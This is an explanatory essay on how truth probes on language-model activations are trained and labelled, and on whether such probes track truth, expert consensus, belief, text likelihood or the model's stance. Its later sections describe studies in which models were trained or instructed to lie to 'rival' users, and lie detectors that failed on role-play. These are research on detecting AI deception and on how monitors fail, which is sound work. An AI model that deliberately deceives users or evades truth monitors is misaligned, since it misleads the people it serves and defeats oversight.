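# Choosing ground-truth labels for probing a language model's representation of truth

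## How a truth probe is trained and where its labels come from

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts whether the statement the model is processing is true. Researchers build them because language models often make false statements in a confident tone, and because asking a model whether a statement is true can be unreliable. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) tested OPT-6.7b, a Meta model that is very weak by today's standards. Given a few labelled examples and then a new statement to judge, the model was right about 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A probe on the model's activations was right 71% of the time.

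People choose the statements used to train a probe, decide which are true, and label each one, because nothing in an activation marks a statement as true. The probe then learns whatever property of the activations best matches the labels, and that property might not be truth.

### Activations

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes a token's list from the previous layer's lists for that token and the tokens before it (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*). An activation is the list for one token at one layer. OPT-6.7b has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list, so a six-token sentence yields 192 activations, and whoever builds a probe has to choose among them.

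Most studies train the probe on the activation at the last word of the statement or at the full stop after it. A token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so in "The earth is round" the activation at "round" is the first that can reflect the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this choice by running a model on a false statement, replacing one activation at a time with its counterpart from a true statement, and measuring how far each swap moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Swaps at the end of the statement were among the few that had much effect.

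Choosing which layer to probe is harder. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that probe accuracy peaks in the middle layers of every model it covers, but the best layer also depends on the statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separate true from false statements about cities in the early to middle layers, but separate true from false arithmetic only in much later layers.

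### Fitting a linear probe

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes to study image-recognition networks, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. The version for truth starts from a list of statements, each with a label: 1 for true, 0 for false. The researcher runs every statement through the model separately and saves the activation h at the last token of the chosen layer. From here on the text plays no part, and the probe has only pairs of activations and labels to work with. A fitting procedure takes most of the pairs, commonly 80%, and finds a direction w (a list as long as h) and a single number b, the offset. The probe's score for a statement is

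w·h + b

where w·h means multiplying each number in h by the matching number in w and adding up the products. A positive score counts as a prediction of "true" and a negative score as "false". The researcher then scores the held-out 20% and compares the predictions with the labels.

There are several ways to find w and b. Logistic regression squeezes the score into a number between 0 and 1 with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and adjusts w and b until the results lie as close as possible to the labels. The mean-difference probe needs no such search. It averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and takes the difference as w:

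w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Marks and Tegmark introduced the mean difference as a way of classifying statements and called it "mass-mean probing". It classified about as well as logistic regression on their larger models, and its directions had more effect on the models' outputs. In Llama-2-13B, they used each method to fit a direction on city statements, then added that direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary. The mean-difference direction moved the model's answers 77% of the way towards its answers on true statements, compared with 13% for the logistic-regression direction.

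The example below shows the arithmetic, using invented activations with two numbers each instead of 4,096. The first four statements train the probe and the last four test it.

| Statement | Label | Activation | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (4, 1) | 7 |
| Madrid is in Spain | true | (2, 3) | 3 |
| Cairo is in Peru | false | (1, 0) | −3 |
| Lima is in Norway | false | (−1, 2) | −7 |
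| *Held out:* Osaka is in Japan | true | (3, 0) | 3 |
| *Held out:* Nairobi is in Kenya | true | (1, 2) | −1 |
| *Held out:* Mumbai is in Sweden | false | (1, 1) | −2 |
| *Held out:* Oslo is in Brazil | false | (0, 1) | −5 |

The two true training statements average (3, 2) and the two false ones average (0, 1), so w is the difference, (3, 1). The offset puts the boundary halfway between the averages, at (1.5, 1.5), where w·h = 6, so b = −6. The score for Paris is 3×4 + 1×1 − 6 = 7.

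*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a flexible enough procedure would find a "truth direction" in any set of numbers by replacing the learned weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. Probes on the randomized model did little better than guessing, while the same probes on the trained model separated held-out true and false statements perfectly. So the labels correspond to something the model acquired in training, though the experiment doesn't show what it is.

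### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the labels. The example probe classifies three of the four held-out statements correctly. It scores the true statement about Nairobi just below zero and so classifies it as false.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. It depends only on how the statements are ranked, not on where the boundary lies. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The measure is standard in medicine, where Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024), in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, give the same definition with sick and healthy people in place of true and false statements. In the example, the held-out statements form four true–false pairs, and the true statement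 scores higher in all four, so the AUROC is 1. The accuracy is only 0.75 because the probe's offset is slightly off, though its direction is fine.

An AUROC near 0 is also informative, because it means the probe ranks nearly every pair the wrong way round. Poulis and colleagues found this when they trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on the same kind of statement with "not" inserted. The AUROC was close to 0 at layers 4 to 10, but the reversal was gone by the middle layers. The probes at the earlier layers presumably detected something like whether the city and the country go together, which matches truth in plain statements like "Paris is in France" and is the opposite of truth in negated ones like "Paris is not in France".

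### The two jobs of labels

Researchers use labels both to train the probe and to score it, and a wrong label causes a different problem at each step.

If someone marks "Cairo is in Peru" as true in the training set, the average of the "true" group shifts and w becomes roughly (3.3, −0.7). The second number in the activation, which used to count slightly in favour of truth, now counts against it. On the held-out statements, "Mumbai is in Sweden" now scores higher than "Nairobi is in Kenya", and the AUROC drops from 1 to 0.75. The error makes the probe itself worse, because the changed w affects the score of every statement it is applied to. With enough random errors in the labels, the probe can't learn to separate true statements from false ones. On medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports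 AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77 for probes trained on real labels and an average of 0.49, about chance, for probes trained on shuffled ones.

An error in the test labels, unlike one in the training labels, leaves the probe unchanged but can raise or lower its reported score. If the test set lists "Oslo is in Brazil" as true, the probe's correct prediction counts as a mistake and accuracy falls from three out of four to two out of four. If it lists "Nairobi is in Kenya" as false, the probe's one real mistake counts as correct and accuracy rises to four out of four. Such errors can also change which system scores best, as *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) showed for image classifiers.

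Researchers usually split one dataset into a training part and a test part, so an error that runs through the whole dataset appears in both. The probe learns a wrong pattern from the training part and then scores well on the test part because it learned that pattern, so a high held-out score cannot rule out such an error.

### Azaria and Mitchell's six topics

Azaria and Mitchell could find no dataset that suited them. They wanted statements that were clearly true or false, were based on information in the model's training text, and covered several separate topics, so that they could train a probe on five topics and test it on the sixth.

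For five of the topics, they started from published tables: a downloadable list of cities, Wikipedia's list of inventors, a periodic table from the US National Institutes of Health, National Geographic's animal pages for children, and the Forbes list of the 200 largest companies. They turned each row into true statements, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". To make a false statement, they took the value from another random row, such as 34 for hydrogen's atomic number, and drew again if the two values matched. For the sixth topic, scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. Two people checked the results, and the 48 facts that either of them questioned were removed. The final set has 6,084 statements: 1,458 on cities, 876 on inventions, 930 on chemical elements, 1,008 on animals, 1,200 on companies and 612 on scientific facts.

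Azaria and Mitchell's probe was a small neural network rather than a linear one. On topics absent from its training, it averaged 71% accuracy with OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama-2-7B. Accuracy varied widely by topic. With Llama-2-7B, it was 92% on cities and 69% on elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the models' training data included much more text about cities than about elements. If so, a correct label can be useless for finding a truth direction because the model never learned the fact.

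Azaria and Mitchell also tested the probe on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself. Three judges labelled these after searching the web, and they agreed almost 98% of the time. Yet all three marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, though Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter. Accuracy on this set was 64% at the best layer, with an AUROC of 0.76, and it rose to 71% when they required a much higher score to count a sentence as true. Part of the error therefore came from a misplaced boundary, as in the Nairobi example. They attribute another part to free-form sentences having less definite truth values than template sentences, even where the judges agree.

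Negation was a bigger problem. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes on a larger model, where they were 83% accurate on scientific facts but only 41% accurate, worse than guessing, on negated versions of such statements. Bao and colleagues later traced much of this failure to the models being probed. Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones in all six of their topics with Llama-2-7B but succeeded in all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

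### Marks and Tegmark's cities, numbers and translations

Marks and Tegmark built their datasets with the negation problem in view, and were stricter about what they let in.

For the city statements they used Geonames, a public list of places. They kept cities of more than 500,000 people whose names appear only once on the list, and excluded city-states and countries that are not widely recognised. They made one true and one false statement for each city, drawing the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements. Otherwise, sentences ending in "China" would have been true more often than false, and the probe could have learned to recognise the country instead of truth. *Represented but misread* (2026), which still uses the set, counts 748 such pairs.

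The number comparisons take their labels from arithmetic. They cover every ordered pair of different numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten, with 1,980 statements of the form "x is larger than y" and another 1,980 of the form "x is smaller than y". The translation statements began as a list of common Spanish words, half paired with the correct English meaning and half with a random wrong one. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked these by hand and deleted any word with more than one good translation, which left 354 statements.

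They then inserted "not" into the city and translation statements and reversed the labels. In the original city statements, truth correlates with how probable the sentence is as text (0.85 for Llama-2-70B), so a probe that only detected likely text would look like a truth probe. In the negated city statements the correlation is −0.63, so the same probe would fail.

Probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the translations correctly in the two larger models. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, rechecked these sets with classifiers that saw only the wording of the statements and used no language model. These classifiers got 97% to 99% of the number comparisons right, which is unsurprising because almost any sentence beginning "ninety-eight is larger than" is true. A high score from a probe trained and tested on number comparisons is therefore weak evidence that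 the probe detects truth. Wording does not explain the transfer result, because wording classifiers trained on number comparisons scored 49% on translations, where the published probes scored 97%.

### Why the claims are simple

Marks and Tegmark wanted to know whether a model represents truth at all. If a probe fails on an obscure claim, the model may lack a truth direction, or it may just not have learned the fact. They therefore used only statements that were "simple, uncontroversial, and unambiguous" and that their models very likely understood. They acknowledge that such statements cannot be used to distinguish truth from what is commonly believed.

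Poulis and colleagues still build on the city statements, and *Social Priors* (2026) describes a probe trained on statements about cities and translations, along with their negations, that reaches AUROCs of 0.94 to 1.00 on other statements. Some newer studies have a language model write the statements, so the label comes from the instruction given to the model. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) prints one such prompt, which asks for 120 false statements and rules out "ambiguous or debatable claims".

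Even labels taken from a gazetteer can be disputed. Marks and Tegmark give "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" as an example of a true statement. Russia has controlled the city since 2014 and claims it, while most governments regard it as Ukrainian. Most of the claims people would like to check with a truth probe, such as whether a new drug works or what caused a financial crisis, can't be labeled from a table, and informed people may disagree about the answer. What does a probe trained on labels from place lists, arithmetic and vocabulary detect in claims like those?

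## What a truth label can stand for

Labels taken from place lists, arithmetic and vocabulary fit other properties as well as truth. For example, "Paris is in France" is true, geographers agree on it, nearly everyone believes it, it reads like ordinary text, and any current model will affirm it when asked. The label "true" therefore matches all five properties, and a truth probe might pick up any of these candidate targets.

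### The five targets

A truth label can stand for truth in the world, meaning that a claim is true if things are the way it describes them, whether or not anyone believes it or could check. Marks and Tegmark target this kind of truth, but only for factual statements. They leave out three things that people sometimes treat as truth: answering a question correctly, being honest about one's opinions, and following instructions. For example, a model told to answer wrongly follows the instruction by writing "Paris is in Egypt", but the sentence is still false.

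A truth label can stand for current expert consensus. A claim is then labeled true if nearly everyone who studies the matter accepts it today, and false if nearly all of them reject it. If the experts are divided, the claim gets no label.

Common belief depends on what most people accept, so a label based on it needs a stated population. Levinstein and Herrmann list "believed by most Westerners" separately from "commonly believed". Common belief also leaves some statements without a label, since few people hold any view on whether scandium's atomic number is 21.

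Likelihood as text is a number. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole statement. Researchers usually add up logarithms instead:

log P(s) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

where t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of statement s. A cut-off turns the number into two labels, "likely" and "unlikely".

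The model's own stance is whether the model treats the claim as true, rightly or wrongly. Researchers have to establish it by testing the model, because a reference work records only what is true in the world. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of Bissau, the capital of Guinea-Bissau. If the city never appeared in a model's training data, the model has no stance on Bissau that a gazetteer's label could match.

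The table shows where the five targets agree. The likelihood entries are rough guesses, and the exact numbers depend on the model. The aether example comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*

| Claim | Truth in the world | Present expert consensus | Common belief | Likelihood as text | Model's own stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plain fact:* Paris is in France | true | true | true | high | true |
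| *Negated fact:* Paris is not in France | false | false | false | fairly high | false in capable models |
| *Popular misconception:* Lightning never strikes the same place twice | false | false | true for many people | high | varies by model |
| *Superseded theory:* The luminiferous aether transmits light waves | false | false now, true in 1880 | most people have no view | middling | varies by model |
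| *Open question:* There is life under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa | true or false, but unknown | no label | no clear majority | middling | varies by model |

When a claim's label differs between two targets, a probe's score on that claim helps show which target the probe reads, so the claim is diagnostic for that pair. The misconception is diagnostic for truth and common belief. No row is diagnostic for truth and present consensus, and adding rows would not help, because anyone who fills in the truth column looks up what experts now accept.

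### The underdetermination argument

Philosophers call a question underdetermined when the evidence fits several answers equally well. Applied to truth probes, the argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers train and test truth probes on claims where the targets agree.
2. On those claims, a probe for any of the targets fits the labels equally well.
3. A high score therefore does not show which target the probe reads.
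4. Only diagnostic claims could settle it. For truth and present consensus, these would be claims on which today's experts are wrong, and nobody yet has the right labels for them.

A probe p is trained to minimize the total loss, Σ loss(p(h), label), where h is a statement's activation. If the truth label and the consensus label are the same for every training statement, swapping one set for the other doesn't change the loss, so training returns the same probe whether we call it a truth probe or a consensus probe.

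This probe's output on other claims depends on the activations. In an invented example, a model's activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones. The second is 3 for claims that most people believe and 0 for claims they reject. A mean-difference probe trained on one true claim and one false claim, where truth and belief agree, has w = (1, 3) and b = −5. Adding one misconception and one unpopular truth, both correctly labeled, changes these to w = (1, 0) and b = −0.5.

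| Claim | Activation | Score after training on the first two rows | Score after training on all four rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and believed | (1, 3) | 5 | 0.5 |
| False and disbelieved | (0, 0) | −5 | −0.5 |
| False but believed | (0, 3) | 4 | −0.5 |
| True but disbelieved | (1, 0) | −4 | 0.5 |

Both probes classify the first two rows correctly. The first probe gets the other two rows wrong because belief affects this model's activations more than truth does. In another model, truth might have the larger effect, and the same training claims would then produce a good truth probe.

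So the argument holds only if the model represents more than one of the targets. Language models probably do. They learn by predicting text that people wrote, and representing what people believe helps with that. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that tracking what is true may help as well.

### Where the argument comes from

Levinstein and Herrmann compare truth probes with an image classifier trained only on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, which may learn to tell grass from sand instead of cows from camels. They think truth is harder to isolate than most properties, because researchers can train only on claims they can label with confidence, and this excludes most claims that would distinguish truth from closely related properties. They list eleven properties that a probe might have learned from Azaria and Mitchell's statements and still scored well, including "true and commonly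 believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community".

An older version comes from AI safety research. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond by predicting what a security camera will show after any sequence of actions. A second component, the reporter, reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they can be sure of the answer.

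Two different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" reports what the AI's internal state implies about the diamond. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. Their answers match in every training case but differ when a thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a recording. The translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the simulator answers that it is still there. The human simulator's target is whatever the labellers believe, which is close to expert consensus if the labellers are experts.

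Christiano and colleagues add that labelling mistakes favour the simulator. If people label 1,000 cases and get 10 wrong, a perfect direct translator matches 990 labels and a perfect simulator matches all 1,000. Levinstein and Herrmann make the same point about probes for common belief.

Marks and Tegmark's caveat about common belief also covers "verifiable" statements and "statements which educated people believe". Bao and colleagues think their probes likely capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts.

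### Probes trained on likely text

A truth label can also stand for how likely a statement is to appear as text, and this is the alternative to truth that researchers can rule out most easily. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a summary of the problem Christiano and colleagues described, points out that models learn to imitate human writing, which contains many falsehoods, so the text a model rates as most probable may be untrue.

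Truth and likelihood disagree in Marks and Tegmark's negated statements, so the argument's assumption that they agree fails there. For Llama-2-70B, France is the most probable country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. For Spanish translations, the correlation between truth and likelihood is 0.95 in the plain statements and −0.89 in the negated ones.

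They also trained probes on likelihood. They had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens, ended each with either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token, and labelled it "likely" or "unlikely" accordingly. The passages made no factual claims. When tested on true and false statements, these probes were accurate on plain translations, where truth and likelihood nearly coincide, but worse than chance on some other sets, especially those where true statements tend to be less likely than false ones. Probes trained on truth labels generalised better, so the models' activations hold information about truth beyond how plausible the text is.

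However, when Marks and Tegmark added the mean-difference direction from the likely-text set to the activations of false translations, Llama-2-70B's answers moved 68% of the way towards its answers on true ones. The direction from city statements moved them 58% of the way. They found this surprising and suggested the 0.95 correlation as a possible cause. That seems right, because testing an intervention only on plain translations does little to separate truth from likelihood. The opposite intervention, pushing true translations towards "false", did separate them somewhat, since the likely-text direction moved the answers 27% of the way and the city direction 89%.

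*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) separates truth from likelihood without using negation. The model first reads a context that makes it more likely to answer the next question incorrectly than correctly. Two other datasets separate truth from the beliefs of the character the model is playing and from obedience to instructions. The paper suggests that these three properties may explain why lie detectors fail on role-play.

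### Levinstein and Herrmann's negation tests

Levinstein and Herrmann showed that a probe can score well on held-out topics without detecting truth. For their rebuilt probes on LLaMA-30b, they used activations from three layers near the end and kept the best of ten probes for each layer. They then tested these probes on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

Next they made the task easier by training new probes on all the original topics, now including the scientific facts themselves, plus 550 negated statements about companies. The table gives the accuracy of both sets of probes.

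| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Fourth from last | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Eighth from last | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

For statements about companies, the probes' accuracy fell from 0.72–0.77 to 0.43–0.56 when the statements were negated, and the extra training raised it only to 0.57–0.63. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had learned another property that correlates with truth in the training sets.

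A probe for "true and contains no negation", one of the properties on their list, would call every negated statement false and be right about half the time. The actual probe's scores were near 0.4, which is worse. It may partly detect whether the words in a sentence belong together, as with the reversed city probes of Poulis and colleagues.

They also tested contrast-consistent search, a method without truth labels that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. It trains a probe on pairs made of a statement and its negation, so that the two outputs add up to about 1 and lie far apart. On LLaMA-30b these probes were right 50% to 57% of the time. At the last layer they gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so they had mostly learned to detect the word "not".

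Levinstein and Herrmann then show that better training would not fix this method. For any statement x and any property B, such as being commonly believed,

Pr(x and B) + Pr(not x, or not B) = 1

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore satisfy the consistency rule as well as a probe for truth.

The negation failure has largely gone away. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Bürger and colleagues whose classifier, after some extra processing of the activations, distinguished unambiguous truths from lies with 94% accuracy on Llama-3-8B. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), negating the statements did not change the AUROC of linear or non-linear probes, though it made the model's own answers less reliable.

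Probes can still fail on other opposites. Garg reports that Marks and Tegmark's probes, when trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, were 7% accurate for Llama-2-13B and 55% accurate for Llama-2-70B. The 13B probe had presumably learned something like whether the first number is bigger. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training set rules out that reading, as the two extra rows did in the invented example.

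### Perfect aliasing

Negation tests show that a probe can read the wrong property. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) presents a case in which two targets have the same label on every training example but opposite labels on every test example.

The experiment is a game in which a system prompt tells the model that an access flag is 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value, and the model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the code linking letters to values changes on every trial. With allies, the true value and the value the model is supposed to report are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be detecting either one. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement "perfect aliasing".

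Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. On rival trials, the ally-trained probe averaged an AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer across three training runs, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. The truth could still be decoded from the same activations, since a probe trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on them. The ally-trained probe's scores instead matched the answer the game calls for. With rivals that answer is always the opposite of the truth, so the two AUROCs must add up to 1, and 0.006 for truth means 0.994 for the called-for answer.

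Aliasing does not always have this result. Two other models learned to give every rival the same value whatever the flag was, and there the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. The clearest comparison used Llama-3.1-8B, which Jayabahu simply instructed to lie to rivals. Jayabahu trained one probe on ally trials under a particular prompt and another on ally trials under a reference prompt. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials under the first prompt, where the targets agree, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

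The probe trained on both kinds of trial was trained on about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, so separating the targets may not account for all of its advantage. The prompt also states the flag's value, so the probe might just be reading a stored copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of trial still reached 1.000 in the deeper layers, but none of the models in that version lied reliably.

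The choice of layer also mattered, because in the models where the ally-trained probe ended up reversed, it had ranked statements perfectly by truth at some earlier layer. Other researchers have fine-tuned models to answer wrongly when given a cue, which separates the same two targets on ordinary facts.

### Misconceptions and confident errors

On questions about popular misconceptions, the true answer differs from the one many people believe. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of such questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares probes trained on whether an answer is correct with probes trained on semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. Only the correctness probes could separate right answers from wrong ones. The link between entropy and correctness was especially weak on TruthfulQA, where models repeat popular errors with confidence.

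The training set has to mix misconceptions with ordinary claims, though. In the invented example, a probe trained only on the misconception and the unpopular truth has w = (1, −3) and b = 4. It gives the plain fact a score of −4 and so classifies it as false, because it has learned to treat popular belief as a sign of falsehood.

Separating truth from the model's own stance requires claims that the model gets wrong. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) used wrong answers that the model confidently endorsed and right answers that it confidently rejected. Directions fitted to correctness labels often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones.

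Lu also fitted separate directions for correctness and for self-judgement in one subject area and tested them in another. In all four models (up to 14 billion parameters), the self-judgement direction always scored above chance and the correctness direction always scored below it. Differences in likelihood or length did not explain the gap.

The probes had correct truth labels and still followed a different target, which is some of the strongest evidence for the underdetermination argument. Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary, so they weren't just reading surface wording. But a probe for the model's stance would transfer too, so transfer between topics can't show whether a probe tracks truth or stance. Tracking stance instead of truth is a serious flaw in a fact-checking tool, but not for someone who wants to study the model's stance.

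### Truth and present consensus

Five targets make ten pairs, and for nine of them there are claims with known labels on which the two targets differ. Misconceptions separate common belief from truth and from consensus. Negated facts separate likelihood from truth, consensus, common belief and the stance of any model that rejects them. A model's confident errors separate its stance from truth and consensus, and misconceptions that it rejects separate its stance from common belief. Better labelling won't separate the remaining pair, truth and present consensus.

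Christiano and colleagues tried to solve the equivalent problem with the diamond by improving the labels. A person who tampered with the camera could label the video, because they would know more than anyone watching it. But a reporter could match those labels by giving the best conclusion a human could draw after considering every possibility. People could use AI assistants to advance science and label still harder cases, but the reporter could then match the best conclusion of the improved science. People could even adopt whatever picture of the world best predicts the videos, but if nothing in it corresponded to "diamond", they could not use it to answer the question about the diamond. At each stage the labels cover more cases, but a reporter that predicts what the labellers would conclude still fits them as well as one that reports the truth.

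The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for other ways to favour the direct translator. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, and gives counterexamples to the main families. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the videos look the same. But a reporter could earn that reward by choosing at random among the situations that fit the video.

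These counterexamples rely on a deliberately strict standard, under which one conceivable failure is enough to reject a method. They do not show that a probe on a real language model will detect consensus instead of truth. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly. But researchers cannot use the labels to confirm this until experts discover their mistake and the right label becomes available.

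For many uses, the distinction between truth and expert consensus makes little difference. If experts are wrong about a share d of the claims someone wants to check, a probe that detects consensus perfectly will identify truth with an accuracy of 1 − d, or 99% if they are wrong about one claim in a hundred. That would be good enough to catch a chatbot's errors about textbook facts. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) take a similar view of common belief in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They accept that common belief is hard to separate from a model's own beliefs and consider their results valuable whichever of the two their probes detect.

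Expert consensus is not enough to label a claim when a model may know something that experts don't, or when the experts disagree. Where they do agree, the share d is tiny for atomic numbers but probably much larger for recent findings in nutrition. A consensus label is therefore a safer substitute for truth when the experts are less likely to change their minds about the claim.

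## When a scientific claim is settled enough to be labelled true

In 1880 nearly every physicist would have labelled "Light waves travel through an aether" true. Experiments supported the claim, but it was wrong. Anyone who takes labels from present consensus therefore needs a way to distinguish claims that may later be rejected from claims like "Water contains hydrogen".

### The pessimistic induction

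Some philosophers of science doubt that there is such a way. Their main argument, the pessimistic induction, reasons from the failure of past theories to the likely failure of present ones. It goes back to Laudan (1981), who in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* attacked the view that a successful theory is probably close to the truth. Realists, who hold that view, argue that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. The argument against them runs as follows:

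1. A theory is successful if it explains a wide range of things and its predictions come true.
2. A theory can be close to the truth only if the main things it describes exist.
3. Many past theories were successful although the main things they described do not exist.
4. So a theory's success is not a good reason to think it close to the truth.
5. Today's theories rest on the same kind of success, so many of them are probably far from the truth too.

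Laudan defends steps 1 to 4. Stanford (2003) notes in *Pyrrhic Victories* that those who defend step 5 think past and present success differ at most in degree.

Laudan's example for step 2 is genetics: if nothing like genes existed, no genetic theory could be close to the truth, however well experiments confirmed it. For step 3 Laudan lists twelve theories, among them the crystalline spheres of medieval astronomy, the humoral theory of medicine, phlogiston and the aether. The aether is the most troubling. It explained reflection, refraction and polarisation, and Augustin Fresnel's version also implied that a round disc's shadow has a bright spot at its centre. Siméon Poisson derived this result as an objection, because it sounded absurd, but François Arago looked and found the spot. James Clerk Maxwell thought the aether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics.

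The label "false" is open to the same doubt. Geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents for about thirty years before accepting a heavily modified version in the 1960s. Someone compiling a dataset in 1940 might well have labelled "Continents move" as false.

However, Laudan's argument is about theories, and a truth dataset consists of single statements. Laudan's own discussion shows how far apart these can be. On one definition, a theory T is approximately true if far more true statements than false ones follow from it:

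Ct_T(T) ≫ Ct_F(T)

where Ct_T(T) is the number of true statements that follow from T and Ct_F(T) the number of false ones. Laudan points out that every consequence tested so far could still be false. If 900 of a theory's 1,000 consequences are true, scientists might happen to have tested only the other 100. So "this theory is approximately true" doesn't license the label "true" for any particular statement in it. A false theory can likewise have many true consequences, and the realists' reply begins there.

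### What survives when a theory falls

Realists argue that the true parts of a false theory produced its successes. *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (Vickers, 2013) describes this as one of their most prominent strategies. *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science?* (Alai, 2022) illustrates it with "All swans are white". The claim is false because some Australian swans are black, but it works well in Europe because the European part is true. Similarly, Laplace predicted the speed of sound in air using a theory that included caloric, a supposed fluid of heat, but the prediction did not depend on caloric.

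Alai also tries to quantify how much a successful prediction supports the hypotheses behind it. Astronomers predicted Neptune's position to within about 1° out of 360°, and a random guess would come that close 2 times in 360. Alai concludes that the hypotheses essential to the prediction had only a 1 in 180 chance of being false. This confuses the chance that a false hypothesis makes the right prediction with the chance that a hypothesis that makes the right prediction is false. The two can differ a lot, since 1,800 false hypotheses would produce about ten correct predictions by luck. Alai answers that scientists don't pick hypotheses at random and that their methods tend to find true ones, but this reliability is part of what the realist set out to show.

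A bigger drawback of the strategy for anyone assigning labels is that scientists can usually tell only in hindsight which part of a hypothesis was responsible for its success. Alai concedes this, and Stanford calls the realists' victories Pyrrhic. Urbain Le Verrier, who predicted Neptune from Newton's theory, used the same theory to predict a planet inside Mercury's orbit that does not exist.

A more useful reply is that specific claims can remain accepted after scientists abandon a theory. Chemists gave up phlogiston but still accept that metals gain weight when they burn, and physicists gave up the aether but still accept that there is a bright spot in the disc's shadow. Vickers, in *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, lists claims that seem equally safe, such as "Smoking causes cancer" and "Human beings evolved from apes that lived on Earth several million years ago". Scientists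 may revise their account of how smoking causes cancer without giving up the claim that it does. Vickers argues that even well-known critics of realism accept claims like these, so a labeller doesn't have to settle the debate about realism first.

### Vickers's 95% criterion

In *What is future-proof science?*, the first chapter of *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, Vickers (2022) proposes a test for identifying claims that will last as long as science does. A claim passes if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of its members would describe the claim as a scientific fact. According to Vickers, scientists have never overturned a claim that met these conditions. A claim that fails the test may still be true and permanent.

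The test uses scientists' opinions because no individual could master all the evidence on a question such as whether smoking causes cancer. As Alai explains the reasoning, science also rewards people who find fault with accepted ideas, so if there were still reasonable doubts about a claim, more than 5% of the specialists would probably express them.

Alai objects that scientists may also agree because they follow one another. Vickers accepts that pressure to conform may be stronger now than in the 1960s, and ultimately rests the criterion on its historical record. That makes it an induction from the history of science, like the pessimists' argument. If scientists can agree for reasons unrelated to truth, a clean record is weaker evidence that the next claim they agree on is true. Alai also raises Stanford's worry about alternatives that nobody has thought of yet. For example, physicists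 in 1880 could not have weighed the aether against special relativity.

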